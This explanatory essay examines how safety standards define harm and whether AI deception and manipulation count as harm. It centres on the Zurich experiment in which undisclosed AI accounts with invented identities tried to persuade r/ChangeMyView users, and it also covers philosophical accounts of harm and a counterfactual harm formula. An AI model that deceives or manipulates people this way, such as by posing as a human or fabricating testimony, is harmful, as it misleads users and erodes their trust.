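# Harms from AI Systems That Engineering Definitions of Safety Leave Out

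## What safety engineers count as harm

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from hurting people. Safety engineers usually count only damage to people's health, to property or to the environment as harm. That definition is nearly always enough for a lift or a chemical plant. It fits artificial intelligence (AI) systems less well, because much of what people complain about in them involves no injury or physical damage. For example, a chatbot can give someone a false account of a news event, or an app can play on a user's guilt to keep her from logging off. Lawmakers, courts, researchers and companies have therefore written wider definitions of harm, and these conflict with one another.

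The engineering definition of harm comes from Guide 51, a short document that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly for people who draft safety standards. Nonphysical harm is any harm other than bodily injury or damage to property or the environment. Most of it falls outside the engineering definition, although mental illness is hard to classify.

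### Hazard, harm and risk in one machine

IEC (2004) explains the vocabulary with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch on the cover cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so the blade stops before a hand can reach it.

The blade is the hazard, which means a possible source of harm. The harm is the injury to the operator if the switch or the brake fails, which could be an amputated hand or just a bruise. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. The likelihood depends on how often someone lifts the cover, how often the mechanism fails and whether the operator can pull back in time. A blade under a cover that nobody opens is still a hazard, but it poses almost no risk.

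No engineer can bring the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The current edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from any risk above that level. The decision may also depend on cost and technical feasibility. For the blade, the engineers might require the brake to engage once the cover has risen 5 millimetres and the blade to stop within one second, with a stated degree of reliability. A machine that meets this requirement is safe in the engineers' sense, even though it may still cut off someone's finger.

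A hazard is a source of harm, risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and safety is the absence of too much risk. If a committee leaves an effect out of its definition of harm, it is also left out of hazard, risk and safety. ISO/IEC ask the analyst to identify every hazard from installation to disposal, but an analyst who does not count an effect as harm has no reason to look for its sources.

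### The word "physical"

The previous edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), counted damage to property or the environment as harm, along with "physical injury or damage to the health of people". The 2014 edition keeps this definition but removes the word "physical". Its foreword lists eight main changes, including the switch from "harmful event" to "hazardous event", but does not list this removal.

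How much the 2014 edition changed depends on whether "physical" in the 1999 definition applied only to "injury" or also to damage to health. If it applied only to "injury", damage to health could already have included mental illness. IEC's wording supports this reading, since its guide refers to the risk "of physical injury or of damage to the health of people", where the second "of" separates the two. If "physical" applied to both, the 2014 edition broadened the definition. On either reading, depression that a psychiatrist can diagnose now plausibly counts as damage to health. It is doubtful that distress short of illness counts. A false belief does not count, because someone who wrongly thinks that a politician has died has suffered no injury and no damage to her health or property.

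The 2014 ISO/IEC edition does mention the mind elsewhere, when it defines vulnerable consumers as people at greater risk of harm because of, among other things, their age, literacy or mental condition. In this definition, a person's mental condition makes harm more likely but is not itself what is harmed.

The older wording has also lasted. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, repeats the 1999 text. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on the use of AI in safety functions, gives essentially the same definition. It takes that definition from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, and so keeps "physical" ten years after Guide 51 dropped it.

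In practice, safety engineering covers slightly more kinds of harm than the texts do. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, describes a tradition that put physical health first and property second, and only more recently included psychological well-being and the environment. One proposal for AI systems would explicitly include psychological harm in the definition.

### What the narrow definition buys

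Strangers can inspect bodies and buildings, which makes harm to them easier to verify. In the 2014 edition, ISO/IEC advise drafters to write requirements that someone can verify, to specify how, and to minimize subjective terms unless the standard defines them. Their example is a required stopping distance, in metres, for a machine travelling at 20 kilometres per hour. Two inspectors who measure that distance will get the same answer. Drafters can also start from accident data, injury records and product recalls, which exist because people already agree on what an injury is.

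The definition also lets engineers set numerical limits on failure. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions, such as the blade's automatic brake, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has a range for how often a function may fail.

| Level | Function that acts once a year or less: probability of failure each time | Function that acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
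| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC gives the blade's brake SIL 2. If the operator cleans the blade more than once a year, the right-hand column applies, and the brake must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of running day and night. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets the lowest rate a manufacturer may claim for a single system in continuous use at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same hourly limit and assumes that a plant operator responding to an emergency will typically fail to take the correct action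 one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred.

None of these figures means anything until people agree on what counts as a dangerous failure. That is easy to define for the blade, which fails dangerously if it is still turning a second after the cover is lifted. The plant operator either took the correct action or did not. If a regulator wanted to allow a chatbot one dangerous failure per million conversations, an engineer could count the conversations that contain a false statement, but she still would not know whether to include a wrong release date for a film, or a true but one-sided argument that changed somebody's vote. People have to agree on such cases before anyone can set the target, and for effects on beliefs and choices they mostly have not.

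Even for physical harm, the numbers are less certain than they look. IEC concedes in its 2025 draft that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or software. A manufacturer may still claim the target rate after meeting all the standard's requirements, so for software the figure partly reflects that the manufacturer followed the required process. Machine learning makes the probability of harm even harder to estimate. ISO/IEC note how hard it is to explain why a learned function behaves as it does. Habli points out that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid naming a purpose or context for it, and without one an analyst can hardly estimate how likely any harm is.

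Under the narrow definition of harm, engineering still depends on values, but only to decide how much risk a society will accept. Engineers can leave aside the question of what counts as harm because nobody disputes that losing a hand is bad.

### Leveson's wider "losses"

Engineers have sometimes applied the same methods to other kinds of harm. IEC 61508 is mainly about the safety of people and the environment, but IEC also allows its use where a failure would have serious economic consequences. In its guidance for the process industries, IEC (2016) includes risk graphs, which are charts for choosing a safety integrity level (SIL), for damage to the environment or to a company's assets. These examples still concern property and the environment, so they show only that the method still works when engineers change which harms they count.

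The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on AI gives two definitions of risk. The first is the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. The second is broader. It comes from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whatever the objectives are. The report describes both definitions as valid for AI but uses only the first.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the clear exception within safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, has analysts begin by asking stakeholders which losses they find unacceptable. A loss can involve anything the stakeholders value, and the usual list includes a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information as well as death, injury and property damage.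 A hazard is a system state that will lead to one of those losses under worst-case conditions.

The analyst next draws the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, she asks when giving or withholding it would be unsafe, and whether it could come too early or too late, stop too soon, or go on too long. Finally, she works out how each of these could happen.

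The same procedure works for harm that isn't physical. For example, a school that uses a homework chatbot could name as a loss that pupils can no longer solve problems unaided. The hazard is a state in which the chatbot supplies full solutions to pupils who have not tried the problem. The command "show the solution" is unsafe when it comes too early, so the analyst derives a rule that the software must ask for an attempt before showing a solution. A tester can check whether the software follows this rule. The engineer's method therefore does not require Guide 51's exclusion of nonphysical harm, which is a convention that committees have good practical reasons to keep.

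STPA is the wider method, but it produces rules and scenarios, not a failure rate, so it has no equivalent of the one failure in a million hours. It also leaves the hardest question, which losses to count, to the stakeholders. A company might list its own reputation as a loss and omit its users' beliefs, and STPA has no test that would prove the company wrong. Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", covering bias and misinformation as well as accidents, but he mentions only physical and psychological harm when discussing what the established methods can control.

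### Four effects that engineers treat as causes

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief by presenting false or misleading information. A shop's chatbot deceives a customer if it tells her that only one coat is left when the warehouse holds hundreds. Some definitions also require intent, which is hard to establish for software and may have to be looked for in the people who built or deployed it. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, and it need not involve false statements. A companion app that answers every goodbye with a reproachful message manipulates the user if he keeps talking out of guilt rather than because he has a reason to stay.

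Those two terms describe ways of influencing people, while the other two, epistemic degradation and loss of autonomy, describe conditions people may end up in. Epistemic degradation is a lasting loss in the ability of a person or a society to form true beliefs and judge evidence. For example, someone who has asked a chatbot for years whether each article she reads is reliable may no longer be able to tell without it. Loss of autonomy is a reduction in a person's ability to make decisions and act on them. An assistant reduces its owner's autonomy if it picks his insurance, doctor and appointments and never shows him the options it rejected, even if every choice was a good one.

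An engineer who follows Guide 51 can consider all four, but only as possible causes of harm. IEC's examples of safety-related systems include "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". Such a tool is included because its errors can affect safety. If it shows a nurse the wrong dose and the patient is poisoned, the harm is the poisoning. If the nurse notices in time, no harm has occurred, even though she briefly believed something false. Habli similarly describes a driving system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog as a hazard.

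The other three cases work the same way. A safety engineer records harm from the companion app if its user stays up so many nights that he falls ill. The engineer records harm to the reader who can no longer judge evidence if she swallows a quack remedy, and to the man with the assistant if it books him an operation he did not need. Without the illness or the injury, the engineer records no harm. Systemic harm, meaning harm to groups, institutions or a whole society that nobody can trace to one event, is even harder to record because engineers build their analysis around hazardous events.

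### Questions for a wider definition

Anyone who wants to count these effects as harms has to answer some questions that the blade hardly raises. One is which baseline to compare the actual situation with. For the operator, the baseline is a working day without the injury. For a voter who has talked to a chatbot, it might be no conversation at all, a conversation with a neutral adviser, or an evening with the political advertising she would have seen instead. She may be worse off compared with one of these and better off compared with another.

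An outcome harm lies in what an event does to a person. When a blade cuts someone's hand, for example, the harm is the injury, and nobody asks whether the process was fair. Some people hold that deception and manipulation involve a process harm, meaning that the wrong lies in how the influence worked, whatever followed.

A definition of harm needs a threshold of severity below which an effect does not count. Doctors share a scale for physical injuries that covers both a bruise and an amputation, and some incident registers and laws set the threshold in deaths and dollars. No such scale exists for effects like a mistaken belief that lasts an afternoon.

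Physical injury is easier to measure, and to enforce rules against, than manipulation by an AI system. If a machine injures an operator's hand, a surgeon can examine the hand, an inspector can shut down the machine, and the operator can sue. A person whom an AI system has manipulated may not know it happened, in which case nobody will complain.

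## Undisclosed AI persuaders on Reddit, and whether deception harms people it does not hurt

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, without telling them. The forum has almost four million members, who post opinions and invite other people to change their minds. Many of the AI comments included an invented life story, such as having survived a rape or working at a shelter for victims of domestic violence. The forum's moderators filed an ethics complaint alleging manipulation, but no injury, illness or damage to property, so an engineer following Guide 51 would not have recorded any harm.

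### How the experiment worked

A member who starts a discussion on the forum can award a "delta" (Δ) to any commenter who changes her view, even in part. The Zurich researchers, who withheld their names, measured persuasion by counting deltas. They described their design in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

Their software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, large language models (the programs behind chatbots) received only the post. In the personalization condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The community-aligned condition used a model that the researchers had further trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software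 generated 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers said they read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

The researchers also told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, though none had. The technology news site 404 Media reproduces the instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

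Sources differ on the number of comments. The researchers' draft covers 1,061 posts, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release holds 1,532 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 34 accounts. Only 13 of the accounts were still active when the moderators listed them, because Reddit had removed the others for breaking its terms of service. The researchers reported that no user had suspected the accounts of being AI.

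The invented identities were often intimate. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a long comment from an account posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, who said he was 15 when an older woman "targeted" him. Another account argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the whole archive and checked a sample of its identity labels by hand. They found that 42.9% of comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. Most arguments that people write on the forum claim no authority of any kind.

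### The reported persuasion rates

The researchers reported that all three kinds of AI comment earned deltas far more often than human comments did.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

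At 18%, the personalized comments outperformed about 99% of the forum's regular users. But profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, had no detectable benefit. The personalized and generic comments differed by 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The researchers excluded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people who found the replies unconvincing deleted their posts more often, the rates are too high. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a critique in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, faults the study for not controlling for deleted posts, trolls and other bots, or how the forum's reward system works. The Decoder's totals imply a lower rate of about 8%, which is still nearly three times the human rate.

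AI quite plausibly argued better than most members. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others, and found that the AI was reliably more persuasive. The paper traced this advantage to the amount of information the AI could supply quickly, so an AI does not need an invented life story to win an argument.

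Covert persuasion may have much less effect on people who have not asked for a debate. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. On Reddit too, more than four in five of the posters in the personalization condition awarded no delta, although the accounts had deceived them as well.

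### The complaint and the answers

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Their announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), says that they would have refused permission if asked. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission authorized to personalized ones without consulting it again. They asked the university to advise against publication, review how it had approved the study, apologize publicly, and require moderators' permission for such research in future.

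Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a note to the moderators in which the researchers apologized for breaking the rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify disobedience. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review. It said it had no legal power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The chair of the ethics commission passed on the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm".

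According to a university spokesperson quoted by 404 Media, the commission had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow it. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers then said they would not publish. In a statement quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they regretted any "discomfort" and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

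The two sides meant different things by harm. The university looked for trauma and expected little of it, while Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that manipulating people without their consent had "resulted in harm" and cited the members' reactions as evidence. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about the forum. She asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Such a loss of trust would be a systemic harm. It is plausible, but she had no measurements of trust from before and after the experiment.

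### Whether one user was worse off

It is harder to say whether the deception harms an individual user. Suppose a woman posts that schools should pay teachers more in subjects with staff shortages, an example from the researchers' draft. An AI account replies, posing as a physics teacher who saw unequal pay divide a school. The story persuades her, so she awards a delta, and she never hears about the experiment. She loses no money and feels no distress.

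On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall without it. Without the reply, the woman would have kept her old opinion. Whether that would have been better for her depends on what makes a life go well, which the account leaves open. If only her experiences matter, she lost nothing. If it matters that people get what they want, she is slightly worse off, because she wanted to argue with people but a machine replied. If knowledge matters, the deception harmed her if her old opinion about teachers' pay was right, and may have benefited her if it was wrong.

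The argument may also have changed her mind without any help from the concealment. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which 955 people talked briefly with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory or some other doubtful belief they held. The conversations weakened those beliefs whether or not people recognized the chatbot as AI. Perhaps the woman would have given the same delta to an openly labelled bot. But the chatbot in that study argued from facts and evidence, whereas the physics teacher's story was made up, and the story was part of the argument. (The verdict also shifts with the baseline, and comparative accounts have trouble with a harm that prevents a worse one.)

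### Feinberg's interests

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, defined harm as a setback to an interest. A person has an interest in something if how it fares makes her better or worse off. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) found that most articles on harm from algorithms do not define harm, and that those that do typically rely on Feinberg. His account is also comparative, but it focuses on particular interests rather than on a person's life as a whole.

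Feinberg distinguished people's larger goals from the basic interests that nearly everyone shares, which include health, a minimum of intellectual acuity and money, emotional stability, and some freedom from interference. One false belief about a stranger's job does not change the woman's health, money or acuity, and nobody coerced her. But the invented testimony could set back a larger goal she cares about if she sits on a school board and is drafting its pay policy. It is hard to name an interest that suffered if she was just passing an idle evening.

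Feinberg also recognized "hurts" and "offenses", unpleasant states that are not harms unless they impede an interest. Many members who felt used when they read the moderators' announcement were probably hurt or offended without being harmed, and the woman who never reads it is not even hurt.

Diberardino and colleagues point out a weakness in this approach: people can have a stake in almost anything. One person may sincerely claim an interest that others find absurd, and another may have adapted so well to bad treatment that she notices no setback.

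### Bad states without a comparison

Some philosophers drop the comparison. For Elizabeth Harman, an action harms someone if it causes her to be in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, illness or disability, even if the alternative was worse. For Seana Shiffrin, a state is bad instead when there is a serious conflict between a person's will and her experience or circumstances. In one of her examples, a rich man drops gold from a plane over an island, and a piece breaks an islander's arm. The islander is now rich and perhaps glad of it overall, but the man in the plane still harmed him.

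Harman's examples are mostly forms of suffering, impairment and death, and a false belief that feels comfortable does not obviously belong with them. One could add it to the list, but everyone has countless false beliefs, and it would be strange to say that all of them put people in a harmful state.

Shiffrin's account makes a better case that the woman was harmed. She meant to debate with people but was in fact a subject in an experiment, so her circumstances conflicted with her will, although she never felt the conflict. Whether it was serious enough to count as harm depends on how much she minds being experimented on. If it was, she was harmed even if her new opinion is correct, just as the islander was harmed by the broken arm despite receiving the gold.

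### A wrong without a harm

Many people will feel that these accounts miss the point, because what the researchers did was wrong regardless of its effect on her. Feinberg distinguished harming someone from wronging her, which means treating her unjustly, in a way that is morally indefensible, whether or not it leaves her worse off. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of a job seeker who is rejected by one company's hiring algorithm because she belongs to a protected group. She gets a job at another company and would have turned down an offer from the first anyway, so the first company wronged her but arguably did not harm her.

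The Reddit case fits this pattern well. The researchers enlisted the woman in a study without asking her and gave her false testimony to change her mind. She could object to that even if her new opinion was better. The pattern also explains why posters who awarded no delta have the same complaint as those who did, which is hard to explain by outcomes alone.

A comparison with another experiment supports this view. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, which is worse material than most of what appeared on Reddit. But the participants knew they were talking to an AI and gave informed consent after a warning that the information might be inaccurate. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory also received a structured correction before they left. The correction limits the damage, so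 outcomes explain part of the difference between the two studies, but they do not explain why consent matters so much to the Reddit moderators, who wrote that people do not come to the forum "to be experimented upon".

Feinberg expected few cases like this. He thought nearly every wrong is also a harm to some extent, so a follower of his would keep looking for an interest that the deception set back.

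### Mill's harm principle

The choice between "harm" and "wrong" has legal consequences because of the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859). Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* states it as a limit on government, which may interfere with people's choices only if those choices harm other people or risk doing so. If the researchers wronged the woman without harming her or anyone else, a strict follower of Mill must oppose punishing them by law and leave them to their colleagues' disapproval.

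Edwards observes in *Harm Principles* that philosophers have defended many different versions of the harm principle. One version lets the state forbid only conduct that is itself harmful, while another also lets it forbid harmless conduct if the ban prevents harm elsewhere. A ban on undisclosed AI accounts could be justified under the second version even if the woman lost nothing, because a forum full of such accounts would be useless to its members. Feinberg's version, for the purposes of criminal law, counts only setbacks that are also wrongs. This excludes wrongs that cause no setback, as well as setbacks that involve no wrongdoing, such as losing customers to a better shop.

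Outside the criminal law, accusing someone of a wrong is often more serious than accusing them of a harm. Diberardino and colleagues note that a harm does not always create a duty to make amends. A company that uses an algorithm to choose whom to lay off may harm an employee a great deal, but if the choice was justified, it has not wronged him. If it had wronged him, it would owe him something. So a critic of the Zurich experiment who says "harm" to satisfy Mill's harm principle may be making the weaker moral accusation.

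The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks the law should not depend on harm. In a 2006 article, he imagines slipping into a stranger's house while the owner is out, napping in the bed on his own clean sheets, and leaving no trace. The owner is no worse off, yet hardly anyone thinks the law should allow it. Ripstein argues that people are entitled to decide who uses what is theirs, so the nap violates a right whether or not it does damage.

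Courts have long taken a similar view of trespass on land. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man had entered someone else's unfenced land with surveyors and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The higher court disagreed, because every unauthorized entry is a trespass. It still presumed some damage, if only trampled grass, which suggests that judges too prefer to identify a harm.

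Ripstein's argument may not carry over to beliefs, since people often try to change one another's minds without permission, and members of r/ChangeMyView invite others to try. But the woman invited arguments under the forum's rules, which excluded undisclosed AI. On this view, the accounts were like a visitor who gets into a house by pretending to be the plumber. A restriction would then rest on consent, and no one would have to show that she was worse off.

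Asking for consent does not have to ruin an experiment, either. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that researchers ask a community whether it would accept deceptive studies in general, without revealing a particular one. The commenter expected most members to say no.

### Autonomy and true belief as interests

Someone who wants to keep Mill's principle and still restrict covert bots can reasonably reply that the woman did lose something. People have an interest in forming their own opinions on real evidence, and deception sets that interest back as soon as it works, even if nothing else follows. An attractive argument for this is that few people would choose a life in which their friends only pretended to like them, even if they were guaranteed never to find out. If such a life is worse than one with real friends, then a deception can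 harm someone who never feels it.

However, false friends corrupt something close to the centre of a person's life, while the woman was only wrong about a stranger's job. The defender also has to explain what "autonomy" means. If it means a person's ability to make and act on her own decisions, a single lie leaves it intact, so the defender must mean a narrower interest in each particular decision being properly one's own.

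How much the lie corrupted her decision depends on what the comment contained. If the supposed physics teacher had only argued that unequal pay breeds resentment among colleagues, the woman could have weighed that argument herself, and it would have been equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Another commenter on Retraction Watch's article made this point, adding that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. But the supposed teacher's comment also offered testimony, which is worth something only if somebody saw what it describes, and nobody had. The woman reasoned sensibly from fabricated evidence, so even if unequal pay does damage schools, her reason for believing it is false.

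The reply therefore seems right about people who were persuaded by invented testimony on a question that matters to them. It seems wrong, or at least strained, about people who changed their minds because of an argument they could assess for themselves. The first group may be large, since so many of the comments appealed to personal experience, but a delta does not show which part of a comment changed someone's mind.

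### Lies, advertisements and white lies

An obvious worry is that this makes nearly everything a harm. If people have an interest in true belief, then a guest who insincerely praises a bad meal harms the cook, and advertisers harm millions of people every day. A harm principle that let the state forbid all of this would not protect liberty.

Defenders can narrow the interest to beliefs that a person relies on for something she cares about. The cook relies very little on the compliment, though she would rely on it more if she were about to open a restaurant. Defenders can also set a threshold and treat the white lie as a harm too small for the law to address. Feinberg accepted that trivial harms are still harms, but he thought the law should ignore them because policing them would probably do more harm than it prevented.

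Advertisements need a different defense because they can influence decisions that matter. The usual one is that viewers know who is paying and discount what they hear. An advertisement that openly boasts about a mattress barely changes the viewer's evidence. One that poses as a satisfied customer's review gives the viewer false evidence, much as the invented shelter worker did on Reddit.

This last distinction depends on what the audience was entitled to expect, which is a judgement about how people ought to treat one another. A defender who uses it must decide that there was a wrong before finding a harm, and then disagrees with Ripstein about little more than whether to use the word "harm".

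Reliance and size avoid the circularity, but they are hard for outsiders to establish. Only the woman knows how much she cared about teachers' pay, and even she cannot say how the physics teacher's story affected her opinion until someone tells her it was invented. The Zurich researchers could have found out by telling each poster which claims were false and asking whether she still held her new view. Instead they counted deltas, and the count would be the same if every story had been true.

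## A formula for harm as loss against a baseline

Developers who want software to avoid harming people need a definition that lets a computer calculate harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed what they describe as the first formal statistical definition. They started from the counterfactual comparative account's test of whether someone would have been "better off without it", and replaced "better off" with a number and "without it" with a specified alternative.

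The number is utility, a measure of how good a result is for the person concerned. The alternative is the default action, which is whatever the analyst has chosen to compare with, such as giving a patient a placebo. For each person, the analyst subtracts the utility under the actual action from the utility under the default. A positive result is the size of that person's harm. If the result is negative, the person gained, and the analyst enters zero. Expected harm is the average of these entries, and expected benefit is the same thing in reverse:

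expected harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

expected benefit = average of max(0, U(actual) − U(default))

U stands for utility, and max(0, …) is the larger of zero and the number after the comma. The zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in average utility, so a company that looks only at the average cannot tell a product that helps 10 people from one that helps 50 and hurts 40.

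The analyst needs a causal model to work out what would have happened under the default. The model is a set of equations for how an action and a person's circumstances produce a result. The analyst changes only the action and keeps the circumstances fixed, including unknown ones such as an allergy.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1. The formula accounts for this preference by comparing each treatment with no treatment. By that measure, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.10 because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it.

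### A chatbot that sells savings products

An invented example shows how deception affects the calculation. Suppose 100 people are choosing a savings product, and a good choice is worth 1 to each of them and a bad choice 0. With a leaflet, 50 would choose well. After talking to a chatbot, 60 do, because 20 people choose better than they would have with the leaflet and 10 choose worse. If the leaflet is the default, the average benefit per person is 0.20, the harm 0.10 and the net effect +0.10.

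Now suppose the chatbot deceived all 100 users by posing as a human adviser, and freedom from deception is worth 0.3 to each. A good choice with the leaflet is then worth 1.3 and a bad one 0.3, while the chatbot's users still get 1 or 0.

| Choice with leaflet, then with chatbot | Users | Change in utility, honest chatbot | Change in utility, deceptive chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, good | 40 | 0 | −0.3 |
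| Bad, good | 20 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Good, bad | 10 | −1 | −1.3 |
| Bad, bad | 30 | 0 | −0.3 |

The benefit falls to 0.14 and the harm rises to 0.34, for a net effect of −0.20. Everyone bought the same product as before, but 80 people are now worse off instead of 10.

This reversal depends on the figure of 0.3. The net effect here is 0.10 minus the value of freedom from deception, so the chatbot does more harm than good only if that value is above 0.1. An engineer who follows Guide 51 in effect sets it at zero. The mathematics allows other values, because Richens and colleagues let utility depend on the action as well as on its result. An analyst could subtract something for a lie, or for a decision that the software took away from the user, but she would need a basis for the amount. Utility is supposed to represent the user's own preferences, and a user who never learns that the chatbot deceived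 her cannot report how much the deception matters to her. People who disagree about whether deception harms a person who isn't hurt by it will also disagree about this number.

The default matters just as much. Compared with an honest chatbot that leads every user to the same choice, the deceptive chatbot causes 0.30 of harm and brings no benefit. Compared with a salesman who tells the same lie, and whose customers choose as the leaflet's readers would, the deception drops out of the calculation and the net effect is +0.10 again. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever uses the formula, just as medical researchers have to decide what to compare a new drug with.

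### Giving harm extra weight

Some people think causing a loss is worse than withholding an equal gain. Richens and colleagues account for this view by subtracting a penalty from utility. The penalty is the expected harm multiplied by a number λ that the developer chooses. For the honest chatbot, a λ of 1 is enough to cancel the net gain of 0.10.

In medicine, penalizing harm can sacrifice little benefit. Using trial data on the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues estimated that a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% and give up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. But a developer who weighs harm more heavily than benefit will sometimes reject the option with the better average result. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, such a rule generally lets more people die.

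Richens and colleagues also prove that, in general, no score for actions and their results can replace the penalty. For any such score, under mild conditions, circumstances can change so that the software scores highest by doing something needlessly harmful, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem does not show how likely such a change in circumstances is.

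### Counting the people who lost out

A real bank could not find out that 20 users improved and 10 got worse, because nobody makes the same first choice both with a leaflet and with a chatbot. If it assigned customers to the two at random, it would learn only that 50% chose well with the leaflet and 60% with the chatbot. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even unlimited data of this kind can usually only place the share of people made worse off within a range. Here the range is 0 to 40 users in 100. It is 0 if the chatbot turned 10 bad choices into good ones and changed nothing else, and 40 if everyone who chose badly with it would have chosen well with the leaflet. The bank can narrow the range if it knows customer traits that predict their choices. For the deceptive chatbot, the net effect is −0.20 whatever the split, but the harm could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.55.

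Analysts can get a single figure by adding assumptions. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and makes her choose from it. This raises average accuracy, but it causes harm whenever an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the shortlist. If shortening a list never causes an expert to fail when the right answer is still on it, the harm is the share of cases in which she was right alone and the list omits her answer. No experiment can check this assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would have done with two different lists. A weaker assumption about average success rates is testable but gives only a range for the harm. Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm using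 data from two studies of human predictions.

### Golf clubs and a cannonball

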